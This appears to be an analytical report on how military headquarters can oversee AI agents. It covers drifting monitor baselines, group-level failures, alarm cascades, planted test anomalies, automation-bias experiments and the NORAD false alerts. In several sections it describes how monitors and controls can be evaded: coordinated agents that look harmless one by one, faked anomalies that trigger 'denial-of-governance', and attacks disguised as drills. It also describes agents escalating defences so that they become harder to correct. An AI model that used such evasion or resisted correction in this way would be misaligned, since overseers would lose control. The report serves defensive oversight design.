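Two independent monitors can still fail together if both compare behaviour with a baseline that has shifted. Suppose a supply agent forecasts demand partly from its own past deliveries and, without any hostile interference, orders 100 litres less each day than the day before. A baseline that averages the previous 60 days stays about 3,000 litres above the current order, which is less than one standard deviation. After four months the agent is ordering 28,000 litres instead of 40,000, but its monitor is no more likely to raise an alarm than in the first weeks of the decline. By then, a monitor using a baseline fixed at the start would raise an alarm on about half of all days.

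Groups of agents can also drift in a way that is harder to measure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "shared-understanding drift", in which agents keep adapting to each other until their common terms and records no longer match the facts. Each agent may reason validly from the information it has, so an investigator would not find a first mistake. The report recommends periodically checking key facts against an outside source and labelling which records agents generated and which someone has verified. For the brigade, that source could be a soldier who measures the fuel in the tanks.

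Keeping a fixed baseline beside the moving one would also help. Whenever the unit's work legitimately changed, someone would have to decide whether to reset the fixed baseline. It is useful for a person to make that decision, because a moving baseline on its own adjusts every day without anyone noticing.

### Normal agents in an abnormal group

Some failures are visible only when agents' results are combined. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a scenario in which 45 agents screen applicants. Each agent's results differ between demographic groups by 2% to 5%, within the permitted 5%, so none of their monitors raises an alarm. But over twelve months, the gap across all 45 grows from 2.5% to 6.8%. By the time someone investigates, half the year's records have been deleted under retention rules.

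An average of figures no higher than 5% cannot be 6.8%, so the rest of the gap has to come from how the work is divided among the agents. For example, one agent might accept 60% of group A and 57% of group B, while a stricter agent accepts 40% and 37%, so each has a gap of three points. If 60% of group A goes to the lenient agent and 60% of group B goes to the strict one, with the rest going to the other agent, the overall acceptance rates are 52% and 45%, a gap of seven points. A monitor that examined either agent alone would find only the three-point gap.

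Suppose 45 military supply agents each normally order 40,000 litres, with a standard deviation of 4,000, and all of them start ordering 5% less. Each agent's average order falls by only half a standard deviation. If the orders vary independently, the total falls by 3.4 of its own standard deviations, enough to trigger an alarm at the usual limit of three. But if weather or operations make the orders rise and fall together, even with a correlation of only 0.1, the total falls by just 1.4 standard deviations and the monitor raises no alarm. A group monitor therefore needs to account for conditions that affect all the agents' orders at once.

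A monitor's silence proves less when an enemy coordinates the agents it watches. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warns that coordinated attacks can look harmless when an overseer views each agent separately, and that nobody can predict such group behaviour by analysing agents in isolation.

Someone therefore has to combine the records, and in a coalition it may be unclear who. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "population-scale monitoring gap" for cases where each organisation can see its own agents but not the pattern they form with everyone else's. It suggests shared monitoring that combines the participants' data. Combining the data could worsen two other problems in the report. One is illegibility, where a reviewer can read each log but cannot piece together the reasoning behind a decision because it is spread over so many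 agents. The other is the saturation of reviewers, since a wider view gives them more to review.

The report proposes ways to test for both. Supervisors can ask reviewers to reconstruct a completed task from the records, then measure how long they take and what they miss. They can also limit the number of alarms per reviewer. When alarms exceed the limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. In the example with 101 alarms a day, a headquarters with one reviewer would exceed any sensible limit before noon, so the commander would have to accept slower agents or admit that nobody is examining most of the alarms.

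### Helicopter pilots that missed their own failures

A monitor can also compare agents with each other instead of with their own past behaviour. Kaminka and Tambe (2000) studied this in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, using software pilots that flew helicopters in a battlefield simulator. In one run, three pilots, two attackers and a scout, were to fly to a set point, where the attackers would land and wait while the scout went ahead to find the enemy. One attacker flew on towards the enemy with the scout because its sensor failed to detect the point. In another run, an attacker did not receive the scout's call to join the fight and stayed behind indefinitely.

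Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar reports from this simulator and from simulated football. The agents involved did not detect the error in any of them. Each agent assumed that its teammates were coordinating with it because no message had arrived to suggest otherwise. Human observers typically noticed quickly, without needing to know what had broken, because they could see, for example, that one attacker was on the ground while the other was still flying.

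This comparison gave people an easier task than they would have in a headquarters. The observers could see a few helicopters on a map, while a corrupted memory in a supply agent has no such visible sign. Kaminka and Tambe also report only noticing the observers' success during development, and did not time it in an experiment. The agents' failure is more informative, because the agents made the same inference from silence that a commander makes when the briefing reads "normal".

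To fix the problem, Kaminka and Tambe had agents infer their teammates' plans from their visible behaviour. But one behaviour can fit several plans. The scout flies forward whether it has detected the set point and is looking for the enemy or has missed the point and is still flying in formation.

Kaminka and Tambe first considered centralised monitoring, in which one agent monitors the whole team. If the monitor always chooses the explanation of the team's behaviour with the most agreement among the agents, every alarm it raises is real, but it can miss failures. If it chooses the explanation with the most disagreement, it misses no failures but raises false alarms. They proved that no fixed rule based only on the amount of agreement can avoid both errors. The proof uses two situations that look identical from outside. In one, the teammate follows the same plan as the monitor, and in the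 other it does not. A fixed rule gives the same verdict in both situations, so one verdict must be wrong.

The simulator showed the same trade-off. Six of the eight versions of the set-point mission contained a disagreement between the pilots. An attacker that assumed agreement missed two of the six, while one that assumed disagreement caught all six but raised false alarms in the other two versions. Using both assumptions and asking for verification only where their results conflict would cut the number of cases to verify from eight to four.

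Distributed monitoring, in which team members monitor each other, did better. The scout caught both failures that the attacker missed, because the attackers' behaviour could not fit the plan the scout was following. Kaminka and Tambe proved that a team can detect every disagreement without false alarms under certain conditions. For every pair of plans the team might confuse, at least one agent must behave visibly differently under the two, and all members must monitor these "key agents". The whole team must also share each team plan, and the true plan must always be among the explanations a monitor considers.

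The last condition was reasonable for pilots with a library of hand-written plans, but it is doubtful for agents built on language models, which compose new plans as they work. Visibility would be a problem in the AICA design, because its agents hide their activity from the enemy and therefore partly from each other. The theorem also covers only teammates that fail, not agents under an enemy's control.

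It also does not cover errors that the whole team shares, so mutual monitoring is weakest when the correlation between agents is highest. In one of the eight versions, all three pilots failed to detect the set point and flew on together. Because they did not disagree, the correct output under the theorem was no alarm, even though the mission was going wrong.

A correct alarm can also come with a wrong explanation. In one test, the scout's radio message had not reached the attackers, which were still waiting for it. The scout detected a disagreement but attributed it to a halt order from headquarters. An officer who trusted that diagnosis would have looked for an order that didn't exist. Kaminka and Tambe found that diagnosis failed whenever the monitor had inferred the wrong plan, even if detection had succeeded.

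### Which alarms are worth an interruption

Even a true alarm may not be worth raising. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, distinguish the value of information from the "value of an alert". The first is how much a fact would help someone make a decision. The second also accounts for how much the alert would disrupt them. A useful fact may not justify an alert if the officer is dealing with something more urgent. An alert about an old fact may be justified if the officer seems to have forgotten it before an important decision.

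In the base-rate example, one alarm in 106 is real. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the staff spend about 27 hours for every attack they find. That time is justified if the attack would have halted a battalion, but excessive if it would have misrouted one truck. Wilkins and colleagues use broad priority levels rather than calculations like this, because precise figures from an inaccurate model can create false confidence.

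They tested the idea in an assistant for Army small-unit operations, which followed a shared plan and warned of enemy contact, late or misplaced units and the risk of firing on friendly troops. It suppressed repeated alerts for 90 or 120 seconds and treated alerts as forgotten after 12 minutes. During 90 minutes of simulated fighting, the software received more than 45,000 events, and the battalion's assistant issued 73 alerts. Domain experts judged that fewer than 10% of the alerts should not have been issued, and none of these were highest-priority alerts.

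A 10% rate of unwanted alerts is far lower than the 99% in the base-rate example, but the tasks differ. Threats are common in a battle, while malicious runs may be very rare, so the same error rates would produce very different shares of useful alerts. The assistant also had a plan that clearly set out what should happen. The 73 unwanted alerts in 90 minutes still averaged one every 74 seconds, and Wilkins and colleagues had no firm data on how many a soldier would tolerate.

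Their system also partly addresses the problem of silence, because its alerts cover faults in the monitoring itself, such as missing data from sensors or team members. Wilkins and colleagues add that it can be valuable to report that the plan is on course, especially when uncertainty is high and an enemy is active. A commander who regularly receives such a report, with the time and source of the last data, has better grounds for confidence than one who hears nothing.

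### When agents react to each other's alarms

Alarms can do further harm if agents respond to them without waiting for a person. In what Sahoo calls "cascade severance," defensive reactions spread from one compromised agent to healthy peers, which then look anomalous too. Each reaction may be sensible given what that agent knows, but it also makes the agent harder to correct, so the commander loses control of the group.

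A simple model, which is not Sahoo's, shows why such a cascade can be sudden. Suppose each agent that looks anomalous causes an average of *r* others to become defensive. If *r* is below 1, one compromised agent in a large group leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *r*) anomalous agents, which is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the cascade can spread to the whole group. Making every agent slightly more suspicious could therefore have almost no effect when *r* is low, but could turn a contained fault into a general one when *r* is close to 1.

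Sahoo's main preventive measure is to have agents flag anomalies to operators instead of escalating their defences on their own. A group of agents also has a collective limit on irreversible actions. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5 points but share a total budget of 25, so they cannot all use their full allowance.

A "Swarm Coherence Score" is meant to detect a cascade by measuring the fraction of agents that respond and behave consistently. It triggers an alert below 0.7, so in a swarm of eight drones the alert comes when the third drops out. The system then sends small test commands to find out which agents respond, isolates those that don't, regroups the rest, and tries to recover the isolated agents in order of risk.

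These controls remain a proposal. Sahoo says the measures still need calibration. In the worked example, the coherence score stays at 1.0 during the crisis, so the example never tests the controls against cascades. Referring every anomaly to an operator also adds to staff workload, and it fails when jamming cuts the agents off from their operators, which is the situation NATO's group designed AICA for.

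Sahoo warns that an enemy could also attack the controls by faking signs of trouble, so that the system restricts or isolates healthy agents. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance". The proposed countermeasures include keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them within approved ranges. The system would then need to record which threshold applied at each moment so that an investigator could establish whether an alarm should have sounded.

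### Who monitors the monitor

A headquarters could add another agent to monitor the monitor, but each added agent would also make errors, and shared causes of failure limit how much extra monitors help. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of malicious runs, and 2% of all malicious runs escape every monitor because the shared log never recorded the relevant action. If the remaining misses are independent, two monitors together miss about 2.1%, and ten still miss 2%. Beyond the second, each new monitor adds cost and false alarms but hardly any detection. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a language model that evaluates other agents may also make the same errors or defer to them.

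The chain can reasonably end at checks that do not rely on the same software and data. One such check is to insert known failures into the stream and count how many the monitor and its reviewers catch, which the same report recommends for testing human oversight. If they catch all of 59 randomly chosen test cases, the headquarters can be 95% confident that the miss rate for such cases is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% would take 299 cases without a miss. These figures apply only to the kinds of failure that the testers thought to include. Reviewers should face the test cases under their normal workload.

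Inspecting a random sample of silent runs works poorly for rare attacks. If one in 198,000 silent runs is malicious, a team that inspects ten a day will need about 54 years on average to find one. Inspection works much better for persistent faults. On any day since the forged message, anyone could have found the discrepancy by comparing the underfuelled battalion's vehicles with the supply agent's records.

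The last check is a person's decision that the other checks are good enough. This decision settles who answers for the remaining risk, so it makes sense even if people are no better than software at monitoring. Whoever makes it needs to know the tested miss rate, the kinds of failure the tests left out, and the number of alarms staff can examine. They also need the authority to stop the agents when those figures are no longer acceptable.

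## Experiments: how well people supervise automation that usually works

When AI agents monitor other agents, people still have to judge the monitors' alarms and notice the failures they miss. Psychologists have studied both tasks for more than thirty years, mostly with students and pilots in flight simulators, and researchers have recently done similar work on people who supervise AI agents. None of the experiments below put a military staff in charge of agents that monitor other agents. They are a better guide to how individuals divide their attention than to how a headquarters works.

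### Steady automation and busy operators

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

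After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability changed. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, meaning that people check automation less when it has usually been right. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, so predictability may have mattered as well as quality.

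The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people caught failures very efficiently regardless of how the automation's reliability varied. This suggests that a headquarters would do better to have one person do nothing but check the monitoring layer than to add that work to a busy watch officer's duties. But half an hour at a simulator is much easier than a night watch, and the experiment cannot show how long such a person would stay alert.

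The result also complicates the common policy of relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes this policy, accepting that people cannot approve every action in long chains of agent work. A long record of steady performance is good evidence of an agent's reliability, but Parasuraman and colleagues found that people were worst at catching failures when automation had performed steadily. The headquarters would therefore be removing approvals just as its staff became less likely to notice a fault.

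### When the aid stays silent

The brigade's watch officer receives no alert about the corrupted supply agent. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment on a similar situation. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

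The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Skitka calls these omission errors, in which people fail to notice a problem because the aid has not detected it. Students with the aid estimated on average that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

On another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of the six on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. These are commission errors, and the equivalent in the brigade would be isolating a healthy agent because the monitor flagged it. Later experiments suggest that some people make such errors because they do not check the other instruments, some because they check but discount them, and some because they look at the contradiction without taking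 it in.

The aid still improved the overall score. The table breaks down the average number of correct responses, calculated from the figures in Skitka's report.

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The aid added about eleven correct responses and lost about six on events it got wrong, a net gain if all events matter equally. The advantage would disappear if each event the aid got wrong mattered 1.8 times as much as an ordinary one. The comparison is rough, because Skitka counted any response to a silent event, even a wrong one, as noticing it. In a monitoring layer, the events the software misses include attacks designed to escape it, and one of those could easily matter more than twice as much as a routine fault. A commander who judged the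 layer by its average performance would overlook that difference.

Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so they may have been explaining their own mistakes. Students with and without the aid rated the tasks as equally difficult, and those with it tracked the target no better.

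### A second person, training and accountability

Putting two officers on watch may not reduce missed events. In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, though the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. Pairs did no better than individuals, and participants across all the groups missed an average of 1.85 of six silent events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. But two people who wait for the same aid to alert them are not independent, and the same is true of two monitors that share a model.

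Skitka also varied the instructions. Participants given normal training were told that they could verify the aid's directives. A second group was told that they must, and a third was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Neither this prompt nor the order to verify had any effect. Teaching participants about the errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 of six with normal training to 2.59, but did not affect omission errors.

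This difference makes sense, because a directive gives people something to check. When the automation misses a problem, nothing prompts them to look, so a warning about omission errors has to get them to check all the time. In a headquarters, training seems more likely to stop staff from isolating healthy agents than to help them find a corrupted one.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in modern cockpits, with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This comparison came from a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

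Students responded more to outside pressure than professional pilots did. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), from the same research group, found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Pilots may already feel responsible enough that an experimenter's instruction adds little. Watch officers could be more like the pilots. If so, naming someone as the owner of a threshold would make clear who must explain a failure but would not by itself make anyone more likely to catch one.

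### Taking over after a failure

Even a person who notices a failure may not be able to step in. They need situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In one well-known experiment, people performed a navigation task with the help of an expert system. When the system failed, they took longer to make decisions, and the delays were associated with lower situation awareness. The most likely cause was that people had switched from actively working through the task to passively observing it. They lost less situation awareness when they kept more control. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* also reports that automation that carried out the task helped most in normal conditions, but people recovered worse when it failed.

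Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 experiments in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA, or degree of automation, rises as software takes over more of a task. More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but worse performance after a failure and lower situation awareness. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

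On average, the degree of automation correlated positively with routine performance (0.51) and negatively with performance after people had to resume the task by hand (−0.34), though individual experiments varied widely. The losses appeared to be greatest when software moved from presenting information to choosing the action. On that evidence, a monitoring layer that shows an officer the fuel orders is safer than one that recommends "close this alert", although the second would save more time on an ordinary day.

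Most of the 18 experiments used students, and experts may behave differently. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full control room simulator. More automation improved the crews' situation awareness, but the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

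Wickens and colleagues argue that this was not a fair test. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the software helping the crews kept working. The measure of situation awareness covered whether crews knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The crews' ratings of their own performance fitted the lumberjack effect.

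The first of these objections matters most for a monitoring layer. In the nuclear experiment, software helped people deal with a fault in something else. The equivalent in the brigade would be a monitor that correctly flags a broken supply agent, and the crews' results give some reason to think this would help. But they provide little evidence about how people would perform when the monitor itself is wrong. Wickens and colleagues agree that it is still unclear how far the laboratory results apply to complex work.

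### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study people controlling several robots use a formula called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on it before it can be left alone again. Suppose each of the brigade's agents can run for 55 minutes between checks, and each check takes five minutes. The fan-out, or the number of agents one officer can supervise, is then 55/5 + 1 = 12. After checking one agent, the officer has 55 minutes before it needs attention again, which is enough time to check the other 11.

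This answer assumes that the agents are identical and never need attention at the same time, and that the officer has no other work and can switch between agents instantly. If the officer needs two minutes to remember what an agent was doing, each interaction lasts seven minutes and the fan-out drops to eight. If each check takes 15 minutes, as a proper examination of an alarm might, the fan-out drops to four.

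Queues form when agents need attention at unpredictable times. In a standard queueing model with the same averages but random intervals, an officer with 12 agents is busy 84% of the time, yet an agent that needs attention waits about 11 minutes on average. With eight agents, the wait is about five minutes. An 11-minute wait might be fine for a fuel forecast but too long for an agent fighting malware.

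Neglect time is harder to set, because someone has to know when an agent's work stops being acceptable. The supply agent's work has been unacceptable for weeks. If the staff take a lack of alarms as proof that an agent needs no attention, they might set its neglect time at eight hours. The formula would then allow one officer to supervise 97 agents, even though nothing about the officer has changed, and a fault that the monitor misses could go uninspected for a whole working day. Fan-out estimates how many agents a person can attend to if the monitoring layer is reliable, so it is not evidence that the layer is reliable.

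### Rare faults and planted test anomalies

People often miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

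In the earlier example of a headquarters with 101 alarms a day, just under 1% of the alarms are real. If officers missed 30% of the real ones, the monitor and the officers together would catch 66.5% of malicious runs, even with enough staff to examine every alarm. At a 7% miss rate, they would catch 88%. These figures are not forecasts, because reading an agent's log takes minutes of reasoning, while a picture search takes seconds. Still, an officer who has closed a hundred harmless alarms has a similar reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

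Airports face the same problem with weapons in luggage. Some use software that adds images of weapons or explosives to X-ray pictures of real bags. The screener has to mark the threat, and the software then reveals that it was a test. This makes threats seem more common, gives screeners feedback that real work rarely provides, and lets managers measure how many threats each screener finds.

A headquarters could do the same with planted test anomalies, the known failures that it would insert anyway to measure its monitor's miss rate. Adding ten bad cases a day to the 101 alarms would raise the share that deserve action from about 1% to 10%. At 15 minutes each, the tests would add two and a half staff hours a day to the existing 25. If officers missed 20 of the 100 cases planted over ten days, the headquarters could be fairly confident that their true miss rate for such cases was between 13%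 and 29%.

Planted failures would probably help keep supervisors alert. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught more failures when reliability varied, and planted failures would make the monitoring layer's reliability seem to vary. Other experiments found that experiencing an aid's failure changes people's behaviour more than experiencing its success. Skitka's participants were only told about omission errors, which was not enough to reduce them. Applying these results to watch officers who supervise agents for months is an extrapolation.

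Planted anomalies may also increase false alarms. Later work on the prevalence effect suggests that when targets are rare, people become more likely to answer "nothing there", but their ability to see the target changes little. Reversing that tendency makes them more likely to report threats in general. An officer who has just missed two tests may start isolating healthy agents, so the headquarters should count wrong interventions as well as misses.

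A fake alarm placed in the officer's queue tests only the officer, while a bad run inserted in the activity record also tests the monitor and the filter. If the monitor misses 5% of the inserted runs and the officer misses 30% of those that arrive, about a third would go uncaught. By recording where each one was missed, the headquarters could determine whether to change the software or the duty roster.

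To test for the supply agent's problem, a tester could give a copy of the agent a forged message about transferred vehicles and see whether anyone calls the battalion. That would test the staff on a case with no alarm, the kind in which neither training nor a second person helped Skitka's participants.

Planting fake anomalies has dangers that airports mostly avoid. Other agents may respond to one before anyone can tell them it is a test, and the monitor may add the fake behaviour to its baseline. Officers may also hesitate during a real attack because they suspect a drill. Someone outside the watch would need to keep a protected list of the tests, reveal each one promptly and suspend them at critical moments. An enemy who obtained the list could disguise an attack as one of the tests.

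Planted tests could therefore measure parts of the layer quite well, because the headquarters would know the right answers. The case for using them to keep officers alert is weaker but strong enough to justify a trial.

### People who check AI agents

Recent work shows that the older findings from tasks with gauges and joysticks also apply to programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that caused visible test failures, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Each participant worked with all three kinds of code while the researchers recorded their gaze, physical signs such as heart rate, and actions on the computer.

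People readily identified the faulty code when a failure was visible, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it. Extra log data would have helped few of them. The brigade's officer could likewise open the supply agent's records, find a vehicle transfer recorded in its memory, and accept it as a good explanation for the smaller fuel orders.

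Dissanayake and colleagues had first interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, which is often sensible. Several realised they had been careless only after an obvious mistake, such as a citation of a nonexistent article. The interviews showed that a person can send many messages and approve many commands without considering the content, so a count of an officer's clicks would be a poor measure of oversight.

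Experienced users take shortcuts too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used software agents at work, 12 of them every day. This was not an experiment, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same large company as the researchers. The developers described setting limits before the agent started, planning with it, monitoring it as it worked and reviewing the result. Because agent-written code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

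The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues would defeat that shortcut. The shortcut also resembles a commander's reading of "no alerts", but a developer can usually read the code and run another test, while a commander who doubts the monitoring layer may have neither the skill nor the time to examine it.

Better explanations can increase people's confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new interface for supervising agents that use a computer. Its designers had found that people missed small but important errors in long activity records and wanted an overview with the option to look deeper. Earlier trials had also shown that people could rely too much on an agent whose overall process looked reasonable. With the new interface, people found errors faster and were more confident, but their judgments were not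 meaningfully more accurate.

Some explanations do not have this effect. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite experiments in which people made better decisions after seeing how a different input would have changed the AI's answer, and relied on the AI less when it expressed uncertainty. They also cite warnings that users misinterpret explanations because of superficial features. A headquarters can therefore judge an explanation by what it lets the officer check. "Orders are lower because vehicles were transferred" sounds reasonable and raises trust, but "This depends on one unconfirmed message; if it is false, the battalion is short of fuel" is more useful because the officer then knows whom to call to confirm the message.

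Faster detection is still useful when an agent is doing damage. But a commander might mistake the officers' greater confidence for greater accuracy, which can only be measured using test cases with known answers.

### Military advice and a NATO exercise

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment closer to military decisions, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

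If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could move them from distrust to excessive trust. But the researchers could not assign background knowledge at random, so something else about the more knowledgeable participants may explain the difference. Task difficulty and overconfidence also mattered. And the participants represented the general public, most of whom have never worked in an operations room or faced consequences for misidentifying an aircraft.

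*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in Tallinn with participants much closer to the real setting. Six teams each had to keep a simulated power network running while hindering the others. Three teams, chosen at random, received a prototype of AICA, the NATO group's cyber-defence agent. The researchers collected the teams' own reports and measured how long their systems stayed up. They concluded that the prototype's automated responses and its interaction with operators needed further work.

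Six teams can show very little about whether such an agent helps. Three teams can be chosen from six in 20 ways, so even if the agent made no difference, the three teams with it would have a one in 20 chance of taking the top three places. In a test that also allowed for the agent doing harm, the chance of so extreme a result would be one in ten. This is above the usual limit of one in 20, so no result based on rank alone could pass that test. The teams were also attacking each other, so one team's poor performance could help another succeed.

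The exercise compared teams with the agent to teams without it. The organisers would have needed to corrupt some of the agents to test whether people notice when an AICA goes wrong. The exercise does show that researchers can assign agents at random in a military setting, which is the hardest part of such an experiment to arrange.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Automation failures are far more common in the laboratory than they may be in a headquarters. Skitka's aid gave no alert for six events in 100, while in the earlier base-rate example one in 198,000 runs without an alert was malicious. Participants also worked for minutes or hours, while an officer may see no confirmed attack during an entire posting. Both differences suggest that experiments understate complacency.

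Other differences may favour the staff, since officers have longer training than students and can consult people outside the system. A logistics officer who hears that a battalion is short of fuel has evidence that no monitoring agent has filtered. But that evidence is rarely as convenient as Skitka's gauges, which were always accurate and on the same screen as the aid. Calling a battalion takes time, and the battalion may be under fire or observing radio silence.

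A staff also divides the work in ways that an experiment on one person cannot reproduce. The officer who closes an alert may go off shift an hour later, and the commander may hear only a summary from someone else. A junior officer who doubts the system may not want to interrupt a general. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* attributes automation bias to technical design and organisations as well as to individual users. For example, doctrine and training shaped how Patriot crews used their system in the 2003 shootings. A headquarters that rewards officers for closing alerts quickly could cause more omission errors than any personal tendency would.

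Most of the experiments also did not include an enemy. Their simulated aids failed on a schedule, whereas an intruder can act on a busy night, set off harmless alarms as a distraction or wait until the staff trust an agent.

Test programmes do not yet fill this gap. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices for military agents but left human supervision largely unassessed, because assessing it requires experiments on people. An army could run such an experiment during its normal exercises. It could plant test anomalies for half of its watch officers, then hide one silent fault in every officer's agents. With about 80 officers in each group, the experiment would have a four in five chance of detecting the effect if the planted tests cut the share of officers who missed the fault from 40% to 20%.

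## Accident reports: when military crews relied on automated warnings

Official inquiries into three military incidents show how crews treated automated reports in live operations. The incidents involved missile-warning computers, an air-defence battery and a warship's combat system. None of these systems supervised AI agents, but in each case people had to decide whether to believe an automated report, and investigators later worked out what the machine had shown and what was true. Inquiries follow only events that go wrong, so they cannot show how often reliance on such systems works well.

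### NORAD: a line test that looked like an attack

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) had an underground post in Colorado that collected data from satellites and radars. It sent warnings to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. NORAD's computers continuously sent a message to these posts to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles.

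In June 1980 a component in the computer that prepared these messages failed and began to write other numbers into those spaces, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, identify the component as a single chip that replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. The sensors and the computers that analysed their data were working, and the false alarm came from a routine check of the communication lines.

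At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because standing instructions required this after any indication of attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After that, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

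Within minutes all the command posts concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons:

- The sensors had detected nothing. The satellites and a radar system that looked for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four posts, by a route that the faulty chip could not affect.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence that a real attack would produce.
- The posts were receiving different numbers from each other.

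The second and third reasons depended on luck, because the chip happened to fail randomly. A fault that sent the same plausible attack to every post would have left only the sensors to contradict it. Something similar had happened on 9 November 1979, when someone accidentally fed a test scenario into the live warning computers, which then showed a mass raid. The incident is an extreme example of the danger of planted test anomalies. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test facility.

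The staff had more time than the crews in the other two cases. A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, though one from a submarine could take much less. The staff also had a lot of practice with doubtful signals. In the first half of 1980, the posts held 2,228 conferences to evaluate sensor data, about 12 a day. Of these, 69 concerned possible threats to North America.

NORAD's staff could not see what their computers were sending, so they truthfully told callers that they had no sign of an attack while their equipment was transmitting warnings of one. GAO attributed the failures of 1979 and 1980 to procedural errors and too few software checks on outgoing warnings. NORAD added a display of outgoing messages and a program that compared each message with its source data, and it changed the format of the line test. The commander now had to release every warning. Strategic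 Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the crews.

Neither report names anyone at fault. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people evaluated the false data correctly and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They were less comfortable with the confusion that followed, in which an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The senators asked whether the staff could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. GAO reported in 1985 that false events had continued despite the fixes.

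### The Patriot battery and the broken transponder

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

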